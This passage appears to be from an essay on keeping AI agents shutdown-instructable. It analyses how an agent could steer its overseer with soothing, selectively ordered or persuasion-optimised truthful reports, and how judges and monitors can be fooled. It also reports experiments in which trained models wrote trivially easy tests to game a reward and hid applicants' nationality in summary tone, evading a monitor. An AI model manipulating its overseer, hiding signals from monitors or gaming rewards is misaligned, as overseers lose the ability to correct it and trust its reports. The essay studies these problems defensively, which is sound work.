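### Vigilance as a constraint

Carey and Everitt propose to write the three conditions into the agent's problem directly. Let C be 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 if not, and let R be any reward for the task. The agent should

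maximise E^π[R] subject to P^π(C = 0) = 1, P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

If any policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns one that does, and that policy is shutdown instructable by definition. In the migration, the reward for honesty had to grow with the value of continuing. Constraints avoid this problem because the agent cannot sacrifice the overseer's vigilance, no matter how many points it could earn by continuing.

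Probability 1 is a high standard, though. If the damage is bad enough that stopping is better, the plain report still fails to ensure vigilance, because one overseer in ten continues after reading it. The other two messages do worse, so the agent would have to stop on its own to satisfy the constraints.

A deeper difficulty is that vigilance and caution both depend on U, the human's true utility. A designer who could compute U could build an agent that maximises it, and would have little need for human instructions. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people from mistakes in the utility function, so a method that requires the correct function as an input treats much of the problem as already solved. Carey and Everitt raise and accept this objection, adding only that instructability might still help with non-obstruction.

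They reply that the definitions give designers a target for methods that don't need U. To help the overseer stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan. Designers could also train the agent to spell out the consequences of its plans, use indifference to remove its incentive to lie, and detect lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, and a related method based on tasks the agent might face in future. Both favour actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but the agent must know what counts as shutting down. Switching off a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, or may achieve nothing if it has handed its work to other agents.

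This reply brings the two views closer together than their definitions suggest. Indifference still serves to discourage lying, but something else has to inform the overseer. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases. In the 2024 thesis, Carey still calls for a theory of how to assure vigilance, particularly how to give an AI system an incentive to supply all the information the overseer needs. Carey also points out that a system might be unable to explain its decisions even if doing so would benefit it.

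In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects to the whole framework because it depends on human utility, and offers a design that does not. The agent has five separate scores, in decreasing order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The truthfulness score is +1 if every message is true of the world and the agent's observations, and −1 otherwise. Computing it requires knowing the facts but not the human's values.

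However, it doesn't make the overseer vigilant. A report that contains only true sentences but leaves out the damaged records gets the maximum score, and so does sending no messages. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. To show that this design benefits the human, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer and applies Carey and Everitt's result. Another theorem bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. It counts lies, excessive impact and failures to defer as failures, but not bad decisions by the overseer.

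### What a vigilant overseer may still not know

A vigilant human compares the total value of letting the agent continue with that of stopping it, so an agent can offset manipulation with other benefits. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant human may let the agent continue. An agent may even manipulate someone into being vigilant, for example by frightening a careless overseer, if it does enough good to offset the harm.

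They defend the definition by arguing that the main danger in shutdown is an agent avoiding it through threats, deception or withheld information, and that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot do this. A definition based on behaviour is also easier to test than one based on intentions, because testers don't have to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function. The test must include the human, since an agent that is instructable with one overseer may not be instructable with another.

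Some influence towards shutdown is welcome. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from a version of the problem in which an agent must not try to prevent or cause someone to press a shutdown button. It drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The plain report in the migration also makes shutdown more likely, which helps an overseer who needs to stop the agent.

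The claim about deception and withheld information is too strong, however, because vigilance is defined relative to what the overseer knows. Suppose that finishing the migration is worth 4 to the company if the damage is minor and −6 if it is severe, while stopping is worth 0. The damage is severe 30% of the time, and the agent can see whether it is. The overseer knows these odds and the agent's policy, and continues the migration unless stopping looks better.

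If the agent always reports honestly, the overseer stops it when the damage is severe. The company gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, and the agent gets 7 points from continuing and 1 for accuracy, a total of 8. If the agent never reports anything, continuing is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 to the company on average, so the overseer always continues and the agent gets 10. If the agent always reports minor damage, it gets 10.7, since that report is accurate in 70% of cases. The overseer is vigilant throughout, because continuing is the better choice given what they know. The agent is also obedient and cautious, so the constrained algorithm selects the uninformative report over the honest one.

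If the damage were severe 70% of the time, continuing after silence would be worth −3, and a vigilant overseer would stop the agent. The agent would then have a reason to speak, since silence would earn it nothing and honest reporting would earn it 4. The constraint therefore encourages disclosure when an uninformed overseer would stop the agent, but can discourage it when an uninformed overseer would let the agent continue. A score that compared the overseer's result with what they could have achieved by knowing what the agent knows (1 against 2.8 when the damage is severe 30% of the time) would count the missing information as a loss. But calculating that score would also require the human's true utility, including how much better one outcome is than another.

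## The case that information and manipulation travel by the same path

Farquhar and colleagues want the agent to gain nothing from the overseer's decision, while Carey and Everitt want it to leave the overseer able to decide well. Both approaches need to give the agent a reason to inform the overseer that isn't also a reason to steer them. On a third view, no choice of causal paths can provide such a reason. Useful and manipulative reports both change the overseer's decision by changing what they believe, so an objective that rewards the agent for useful changes in belief will tend to reward manipulative ones too.

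In the Arbital wiki entry *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that AIs have an incentive to manipulate people by default. If achieving any of an AI's goals involves interacting with its users or programmers, it has a reason to optimise those people along with everything else. Even an AI that follows instructions has a reason to steer users towards giving easy ones, because it expects to succeed at those more often. In *User maximization* (2016), Yudkowsky attributes the problem to how the AI's objective is written. If the AI chooses its policy to maximise some quantity, and the user's instructions are a variable inside that quantity rather than a constant outside it, the designers have told the AI to optimise the user.

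A path-specific objective treats the overseer's decision H as a constant, fixed at the value it would have had if the agent had stayed silent. But the agent still needs a reward for reporting. If that reward depends on how the overseer interprets the report, the objective again depends on the overseer's response to the agent.

### A belief with two uses

We can add a node B to the migration diagram for what the overseer believes after reading the report. Suppose comparing reports with the records is too slow, so the designers replace the accuracy point with a rating from the overseer. A plain report gets 1, and a report that is accurate but soothing gets 1.5. The soothing report might open with the many records that arrived safely and mention the damaged ones near the end. After reading it, the overseer continues with probability 0.4, instead of 0.1 after the plain report. Silence gets 0,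 and so does a false report, because we assume in the designers' favor that the overseer always finds out before giving the rating, though too late for the decision.

The report now affects B, and B affects both H and the rating. The designers can remove any of these arrows from the objective by substituting what would have happened if the agent had sent no report.

| Arrow removed | Plain report | Soothing report | False report | Nothing |
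|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5.5 | 9 | 5 |
| B → H | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| B → rating | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Report → B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plain report never outscores all the alternatives. Removing the arrow from B to H stops the agent from lying, but the soothing report then beats the plain one by 6.5 to 6 because the path through B to the rating is still open. The agent soothes the overseer to gain the extra half point, not to influence the decision to continue, but the overseer still becomes four times as likely to continue. Removing the arrow from the report to B takes away the incentive to soothe, but nothing the agent writes can then affect the rating, so the agent has no motive to inform the overseer either.

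A finer diagram might split B into the overseer's beliefs about the damage and their worry, and remove only the path through worry. That would require separating a message's content from its presentation.

### Explanation and manipulation

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the indifference methods, doubts that designers who drop the rating can say what they should reward instead. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't get through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos to put on top. It would be better for the valet to pick a representative selection, or to ask the billionaire how he wants to judge his grandnephews and pick photos that bear on that.

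But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery. The valet could coax him into admitting it, ignore it, or quietly choose photos with flattery in mind, and it isn't clear which keeps the billionaire in control. The problem is harder if he wants to leave the money to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. Lessons that stress administrative costs, animals or his own community would all fit his present values but lead to different wills.

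Designers could forbid recognisable tricks, such as threats and slanted information, and Armstrong thinks an agent could plausibly learn to avoid them from examples. But the ban achieves little if the agent can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He concludes that strong corrigibility has to be defined by comparing what the person ends up believing, valuing or doing with some idealised version of what they should. An agent that can make this comparison has already mostly worked out what people value, and might as well act on those values directly. Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance faces much the same objection.

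Armstrong puts the point more bluntly in *How much can value learning be disentangled*. Anyone explaining something difficult to a less informed listener simplifies, leaves things out, and stresses whatever will help. A clever manipulator does the same, and can do it using only true statements, or even the whole truth in a carefully chosen order. The only difference Armstrong finds is whether the listener understands the situation better at the end. If designers could measure and reward that understanding, they would be giving the agent an incentive to produce a particular state of mind, which is what they were trying to avoid. He still thinks that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, and that banning it may help.

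I would not call these cases equally damaging for an overseer's decision.

The billionaire's question about charities has no answer independent of his values, whereas the number of damaged records is a fact. Armstrong's argument is stronger when a report changes what the overseer wants than when it changes only what they know.

### Two cases with the same mathematics

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of the argument about wants. In one example, a system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. In the other, a digital personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. Before the influence, both people score being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100. Afterwards, they score being left alone at −100 and being influenced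 at 100.

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would be glad that it nudged Diana. But the two cases have identical states, actions, probabilities and scores, so a general rule that uses only these must treat them alike. If the rule adds up each moment's score as the person sees it at that moment, then over three steps influencing the person scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, against 30 for doing nothing, and the system influences both. If the rule uses their initial preferences throughout, the system leaves both alone. Armstrong's *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* makes a similar observation about a model in which an AI can force heroin on someone, who then seeks out more. It replaces the heroin with a single sock and the craving with a search for another sock, and the same formal structure then describes something quite acceptable.

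Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They class the work of Farquhar and colleagues with objectives that judge each step by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. Under such an objective, the AI would not help people improve their preferences beyond what they would have managed alone. It can also push people into lives they would hate. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he would never try it and would keep longing for it, so the AI would push him into it. One of the more cautious objectives permits only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, which in the cases of Bob and Diana rules out everything except inaction.

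This doesn't carry over directly to an overseer reading about damaged records. Carroll and colleagues say that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, and suggest that one could score outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. An overseer who stops the migration after learning about the damage still wants what they wanted before. But people's beliefs and wants are hard to separate in practice, as the same paper says, and somebody has to know which beliefs are correct.

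### Persuasion with honest evidence

Requiring the agent to tell the truth may not prevent manipulation. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an honest persuader can still gain, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the full result. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and draws the correct conclusion from the result.

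Put the agent in the prosecutor's place. It has a plan for continuing the migration, and it and the overseer both think there is a 0.3 chance that the plan is safe. The overseer continues if that chance is at least 0.5. Without further evidence they would always stop, and with full disclosure they would continue 30% of the time. The agent instead runs a test that always passes a safe plan and passes an unsafe one with probability 3/7. The chance of a pass is

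0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the chance that a plan is safe, given that it passed, is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the overseer to continue, so the agent gets approval 60% of the time, twice as often as under full disclosure. If the test passed more unsafe plans, a pass would no longer persuade the overseer, and if it passed fewer, the agent would get fewer approvals.

The agent can do this because rational updating constrains only the average of the overseer's beliefs. After a fail, the overseer is certain that the plan is unsafe. After a pass, they think it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The average probability that the plan is safe is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as before the test. The overseer's certainty after a fail does not hurt the agent, since the overseer would have stopped anyway.

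The test does not make the overseer more accurate. Stopping every plan would have been right 70% of the time. With the test, the overseer is right about the safe plans (30% of all plans) and the unsafe plans that fail (40%), which is again 70%. Full disclosure would have made them right every time. Yet if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overseer is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, because they never continue when stopping would be better given what they know.

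The model assumes that the agent can't hide a result. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the agent can withhold results, as long as the overseer can verify what the agent sends and knows which test it ran. They also show that no other form of communication, even one that allows lying, would gain the agent more. That limit depends on the overseer reasoning perfectly, so the example is a mild one.

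The agent chose the lax test only to gain approval, so removing H from its objective removes its reason for that choice. Truthfulness therefore can't replace a path-specific objective. Combining the two is still not enough, because the agent would then be indifferent between the lax test and a fully informative one, and would run whichever took fewer resources.

### Judging the motive instead of the path

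Several people who replied to Armstrong thought he was looking in the wrong place for the difference between informing and manipulating. Rohin Shah argued that corrigibility also concerns the agent's motives. In the charity case, it would be wrong for the AI to steer the billionaire towards administrative costs in order to make charities easier for itself to evaluate, but acceptable to raise the subject because he is known to be frugal. The conversation might be the same in both cases. This view is close to that of Farquhar and colleagues.

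Paul Christiano proposed testing the AI's motive by asking what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants the user to believe X, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it has to keep its other answers consistent with the lie, and further questions are likely to expose it. Armstrong replied that truthful answers can also mislead. The valet could truthfully say that he is doing his best to help the billionaire write his will.

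Wei Dai's objection applies even to an AI with no bad motive. Suppose an AI openly offers to set out the arguments for and against some moral view, but it overrates certain kinds of argument, and its effort to explain them clearly also makes them very convincing. The user could ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still be persuaded of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He was aiming for an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and did not expect it to prevent every moral error.

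*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A path-specific objective acts on the first two. Armstrong himself estimates that indifference and similar techniques can at best turn manipulation into a random walk, in which the agent's influence no longer pushes towards a goal. This would be useful to an overseer, since errors in both directions are easier to tolerate than a steady push towards continuing, but it leaves open how to get a good report.

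### What it costs to keep the informative path open

The most direct answer to the belief-node dilemma is to restore the accuracy point. That point is scored against the records, so it reaches the agent by a path that doesn't pass through B. The claim that no path separates informing from manipulating is therefore too strong where somebody can check the facts.

However, the agent now has no reason to prefer the plain report to the soothing one, or to a list of ten thousand damaged record numbers that the overseer can't make sense of. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that an AI can't successfully explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. It calls for an AI that notices where people are confused and works out how to clear up the confusion, which means optimising what they end up believing.

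The designers could quiz the overseer after the report and reward the agent for answers that match the records. This reopens the path through B, but the agent gains only by making those particular beliefs accurate. That seems a reasonable goal for a factual question, even if Armstrong would still count it as aiming at a mental state. The weakness is that the reward covers only the questions the designers choose. If they ask how many records are damaged but not whether anyone can restore them, the agent has a reason to focus the overseer's attention on the number and no reason to mention whether the records can be restored.

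Letting the overseer choose the question or the test takes that choice away from the agent. In the persuasion example, an overseer who can choose any test picks the fully informative one, continues 30% of the time and is always right. But an overseer who has never seen this kind of fault may not know what to ask for, and may need the agent to tell them which tests exist and which matter. They would then be in the same position as the billionaire asking for lessons about charity.

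The designers could also limit the format of the answer, for example to a count of damaged records and a yes or no on whether backups exist. This leaves little room for tone, order or emphasis, but it also omits anything the designers didn't think of, such as a backup that the system will overwrite at midnight. Nor does a short answer protect against manipulation if the agent can choose how the answer depends on the facts. The lax test returned only "pass" or "fail", and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can make this choice loses nothing by sending only a recommended action.

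All of these remedies become harder to apply when the overseer asks about the future, such as whether a proposed repair will work, because no record contains the answer yet. The designers could wait and score the forecast against the outcome, but they will see the outcome only if the overseer lets the agent continue. An agent that correctly warns of failure and is shut down as a result never earns its point, while one that predicts success earns the point whenever the repair works, so the score depends on H again. To hold H fixed, the designers would have to estimate whether a repair that nobody carried out would have worked. If they ask the overseer to judge the forecast instead, they are again rewarding the agent for what the overseer believes.

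## The case for judging messages by rules and advance approval

A judge could read an agent's report, or its plan to send one, and decide whether it is acceptable before the report has any effect. Nobody would then have to trace how the report changes the overseer's beliefs, or wait for an outcome that may never come. The judge can be a person or another AI system, and can rely on opinion or written rules. The agent's reward for the report must depend on this verdict, not on what happens afterward.

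### Rating a report the agent did not send

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed training agents on approval instead of results. One weakness is that an agent's action may affect the person who is about to rate it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other.

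Suppose the overseer in the migration would rate the plain report 1 and the false report 0, but receiving the false report relieves them so much that they add 3 points to whatever they rate next. If they rate the report they received, the false one gets 3 and the plain one gets 1, so training makes lying more common. Under decoupled approval, the overseer's mood still depends on the report the agent sent, but the report they rate is chosen independently of it. If the agent lies half the time, relief adds an average of 1.5 points to either rating. The plain report then averages 2.5 and the false one 1.5, so the plain report keeps its one-point lead.

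The general argument takes one line. Let a be the report the agent sends, a′ the report the overseer rates, A(a′) the undistorted rating, and c(a) whatever the sent report adds to it. Training shifts the policy π in the direction ∇ log π(a′), which makes a′ more likely, in proportion to the rating. On average,

E[(A(a′) + c(a)) ∇ log π(a′)] = E[A(a′) ∇ log π(a′)]

The distortion drops out because a and a′ are independent and ∇ log π(a′) averages to zero. In the diagram, this cuts the path from the sent report, through the overseer's state of mind, to that report's own reward.

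To check that decoupling caused any improvement, Uesato and colleagues included otherwise identical agents that received ratings of the action they had just taken. They also tried a more direct remedy, using a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise tampering and penalise it.

Decoupling works better for an agent that might break a sensor than for one that writes reports. The overseer has to read a report to rate it, so a soothing report will soothe them before they give their rating. In the earlier example, the overseer would still give the soothing report 1.5 points and the plain one 1 if the agent had sent neither. This distortion comes from a′, the report being rated, so decoupling does not remove it.

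### Rewarding each step for its expected merit

Sebastian Farquhar, one of the three people behind path-specific objectives, later worked on a method that needs no delicate state or default action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, chooses its action at step i to maximise

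r_i + E[γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later ones. A MONA agent maximises only

r_i^I + r_i^A

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is promising.

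In the migration, the 10 points for continuing arrive after the overseer's decision, so under MONA they don't count towards the choice of report. If a checker compares the report with the records, the plain report earns 1 and the others 0. This gives the same choice as the path-specific objective, and nobody has to say what the overseer would have done after silence. But unlike that objective, MONA removes every path from the report through later states to later rewards, including harmless ones, such as the benefit of a clear report to a later repair. The overseer has to anticipate those benefits and include them in the approval.

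Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, but it still has one on the immediate reward and the approval. They point out that the agent could therefore gain by making a human rater believe that its action will turn out well.

The MONA paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The false report that earns reward only when the overseer continues is a multi-step hack, and MONA removes the incentive for it. A report that pleases its rater is a single-step hack, which MONA does not address. The paper gives sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, as an example of what the method cannot solve.

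### Two experiments with language models

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two tasks of two steps each. MONA agents and ordinary agents received the same reward at each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

In the first task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote code. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The ordinary agents learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, for example tests that all had the same right answer. They scored highly in training and poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents scored lower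 in training and better on the separate tests. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds for each method. (They had also told the model it was a "bad programmer", since it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it, and they think this affected what it explored.)

The second task is closer to the overseer's problem because one step writes a text and the next makes a decision from it. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. A second copy of Gemini Flash, which did not learn during the experiment, penalised any mention of nationality, even an implicit one. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time.

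Over five seeds, the ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while their penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA agents scored about as high as is possible without it. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not.

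The ordinary agents had encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of their summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, and the model rejected the application that described her as English.

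In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide nationality. But it shows that ordinary training can turn emphasis into a private signal that a monitor misses even when it reads every word, and that MONA prevented this when the signal was useful only at the next step.

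### Approval that depends on outcomes

In the loan task, the researchers tried to improve the approval by basing it on what each summary led to. They passed the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the quality of that model's decision as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, since the decision-maker never changed. But it soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to the profitable decision, and nationality again affected who got a loan.

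The equivalent mistake in the migration would be to rate a report by showing it to a stand-in overseer and checking whether the work gets finished. That would put the path through the overseer's decision back into the agent's objective. Comparing the report with the records is safe because the damage existed before the agent wrote anything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. They disagree with a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcome of an AI's answer. Seeing outcomes helps a rater notice that a pleasing answer was bad, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence the outcomes the rater will see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend combining advance approval with some other defence against sycophancy.

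Advance approval can also rule out good actions whose merit the overseer cannot see. The researchers doubt that MONA could have found the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to the humans watching. For current systems, they would try better monitoring before turning to MONA. The drawback seems smaller for reports than for most actions, because a report whose merit the overseer cannot see has probably not informed them.

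### How developers define permitted influence

A judge needs a standard for approving messages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest that an AI approver could apply written principles, and several developers now publish such principles for their models. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them and lists eight open problems.

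Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, restricts how Claude models may persuade people. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It should also be suspicious of any influence that it would not be comfortable disclosing or that the person would be upset to discover. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but uses rules where mistakes would be very harmful or where the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model.

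The test of openness works well on an agent that knows what it is doing. If an agent put the damaged records near the end to keep the overseer calm, it would have to admit this, and the overseer would object. But an agent may have picked up the habit in training without knowing it, and then it would have nothing to admit. In the loan task, the model's summaries gave no sign that nationality had affected them.

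OpenAI relies more on rules. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, even a benevolent one, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal as a company, and that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

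In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version built around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under this version, a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and may raise these considerations with the user. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, describes an example in which a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Both placing the order immediately and refusing to place it break the rule. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait.

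That is a usable way to distinguish helping someone decide from deciding for them. It is easiest to apply when the user already has the facts. The migration overseer does not have them, and any question the agent asks will draw attention to some facts and away from others.

Microsoft has gone furthest towards ranking the considerations. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, places human control above finishing a task. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft intends it to guide the models it develops from 2027.

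### What a model may say about its own shutdown

All three companies forbid their models to resist shutdown, but OpenAI and Anthropic let them voice disagreement. Under OpenAI's new rules, a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. It may not hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. If it disagrees with a decision, it should say so through a legitimate channel if one exists. These rules belong to the highest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so no developer or user can switch them off. According to 日本時事新聞, the August 2026 version already forbade models to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

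Anthropic likewise allows Claude to disagree strongly through legitimate channels and to refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but Claude may not use deception or sabotage to prevent people from stopping or retraining it. Microsoft's draft bars models from hiding their reasoning or resisting shutdown, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

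Suppose the migration agent believes that stopping halfway would leave the company's records split between two databases. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, it can tell the overseer so and recommend continuing, provided it also reports the damage. An agent with a path-specific objective would gain nothing by making that argument, even if it were correct. The rules let the agent try to influence the decision but restrict how it does so. OpenAI's rules also forbid the agent from concealing the damage, which indifference alone does not.

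Agents may not follow the rules. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec but acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. A rule about single messages can also miss a pattern across them. An agent that repeats the same true objection in twenty successive messages may eventually wear the overseer down, even though a judge would have approved each message on its own.

### Defining manipulation by its mechanism

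Rules against manipulation need a definition that a judge can apply to a text. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024, Google DeepMind) bases its definition on how the persuasion works. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information. The paper also distinguishes between harms from the outcome of persuasion and harms from the process, so someone frightened into a good decision has still been harmed.

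Advance approval requires a test that a judge can apply before the listener forms a belief. A judge can check a message for manipulative mechanisms at that point, but can't yet apply Armstrong's criterion, which is whether the listener understands the situation better at the end. El-Sayed and colleagues propose several uses for their list of mechanisms, including writing prompts that tell a model to avoid them and building classifiers, either prompted or specially trained, to detect them.

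But some of the listed mechanisms, such as building rapport and tailoring a message to its reader, also occur in good explanations. A database engineer and a finance director should get different reports on the same fault, so a judge who penalised all tailoring would make the reports worse. The judge has to decide whether the tailoring helped the reader understand or took advantage of what they were likely to overlook, which requires knowing who the reader is and what the facts are.

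### When the message sways the judge

A judge who applies written rules still reads the agent's messages and can be influenced by them. If training rewards the agent for getting the judge's approval, the agent gains from whatever makes the judge approve, and models can learn to mislead their raters.

The judge can at least be someone other than the overseer, with access to the records and no stake in the migration. Such a judge would catch the false report and would also notice if the damaged records were missing. The overseer could do neither alone. Misleading emphasis is harder to catch, because the soothing report contains everything the records do. The designers could add a rule that the most serious fault must come first, but the agent could comply and then follow it with reassurance. The agent would still have a reason to search for loopholes, just as Soares and colleagues expected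 an agent would under penalties for deception.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses a slanted report 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority misses it about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). If the same phrasing fools all of them, the figure stays at 30%. Training makes this worse because it favours reports that fool all three.

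For the same reason, agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, and it matters which cases they agree on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in OpenAI's document, so these examples teach little about difficult cases. Judges could agree on all those examples and still disagree about the soothing report, which one might call considerate and another misleading. If the designers refused approval whenever the judges disagreed, agents would learn to avoid any phrasing that some judge dislikes, including blunt warnings.

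Another option is to have a separate system reduce each report to a list of claims, and to show the judge only that list and the records. This would keep the report's tone and order from swaying the judge, but the judge would also be unable to object to them.

The loan experiment suggests a better check. The monitor found almost nothing by reading the summaries, but the researchers found the bias by changing the nationality and comparing the results. Designers could test reports the same way by keeping the damage fixed, changing how many points the agent gets for continuing, and comparing what it writes. If the report becomes more reassuring as the points increase, the agent is slanting it to influence the decision, and designers can see this without defining manipulation. The check requires many runs in which the agent cannot tell that it is being tested. It also finds only slant that varies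 with the reward, so it would miss an agent that had learned to reassure every overseer regardless of the reward.

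## Whether removing the incentive is enough when side effects remain

An agent that gains nothing by reassuring its overseer may still do so. It may have learned a soothing style in training, or the most accurate description of the damage may sound calm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a path-specific objective may still affect the delicate state systematically while pursuing something else, so they need that state to be stable, meaning hard to harm by accident.

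### What stability requires

Their example of a state that is both manipulable and stable is a puzzle box. It opens easily when pressed in the right spots, but not when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also compare this to computer security, where making a website's users type a command before it deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems that resist accidents but not deliberate attacks.

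A single harmful result of ordinary behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. If some message could manipulate the overseer, an agent with no motive to send it might still send it by chance, so no manipulable state is stable against everything an agent might do. Researchers can only measure how often harm occurs with particular agents and people. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call stability an empirical matter and a matter of degree, and add that earlier methods of the same form relied on it implicitly.

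They think the assumption is reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as people's political preferences. The migration overseer fits neither description well. Nobody can isolate the overseer from the reports the job depends on, and the overseer hears from one agent, not several rivals who might correct each other.

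### Side effects that the reward encourages

Unintended influence can also be systematic. Koen Holtman gave a useful example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A recommender plans a sequence of five posts, each with a link to the next. Users follow a link to a post about cats with probability 0.5. They follow a link to a post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one becomes so interested that they follow every later panda link. The expected numbers of clicks are

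cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

pandas: 5 × 0.4 = 2

pandas, if interests stayed the same: 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

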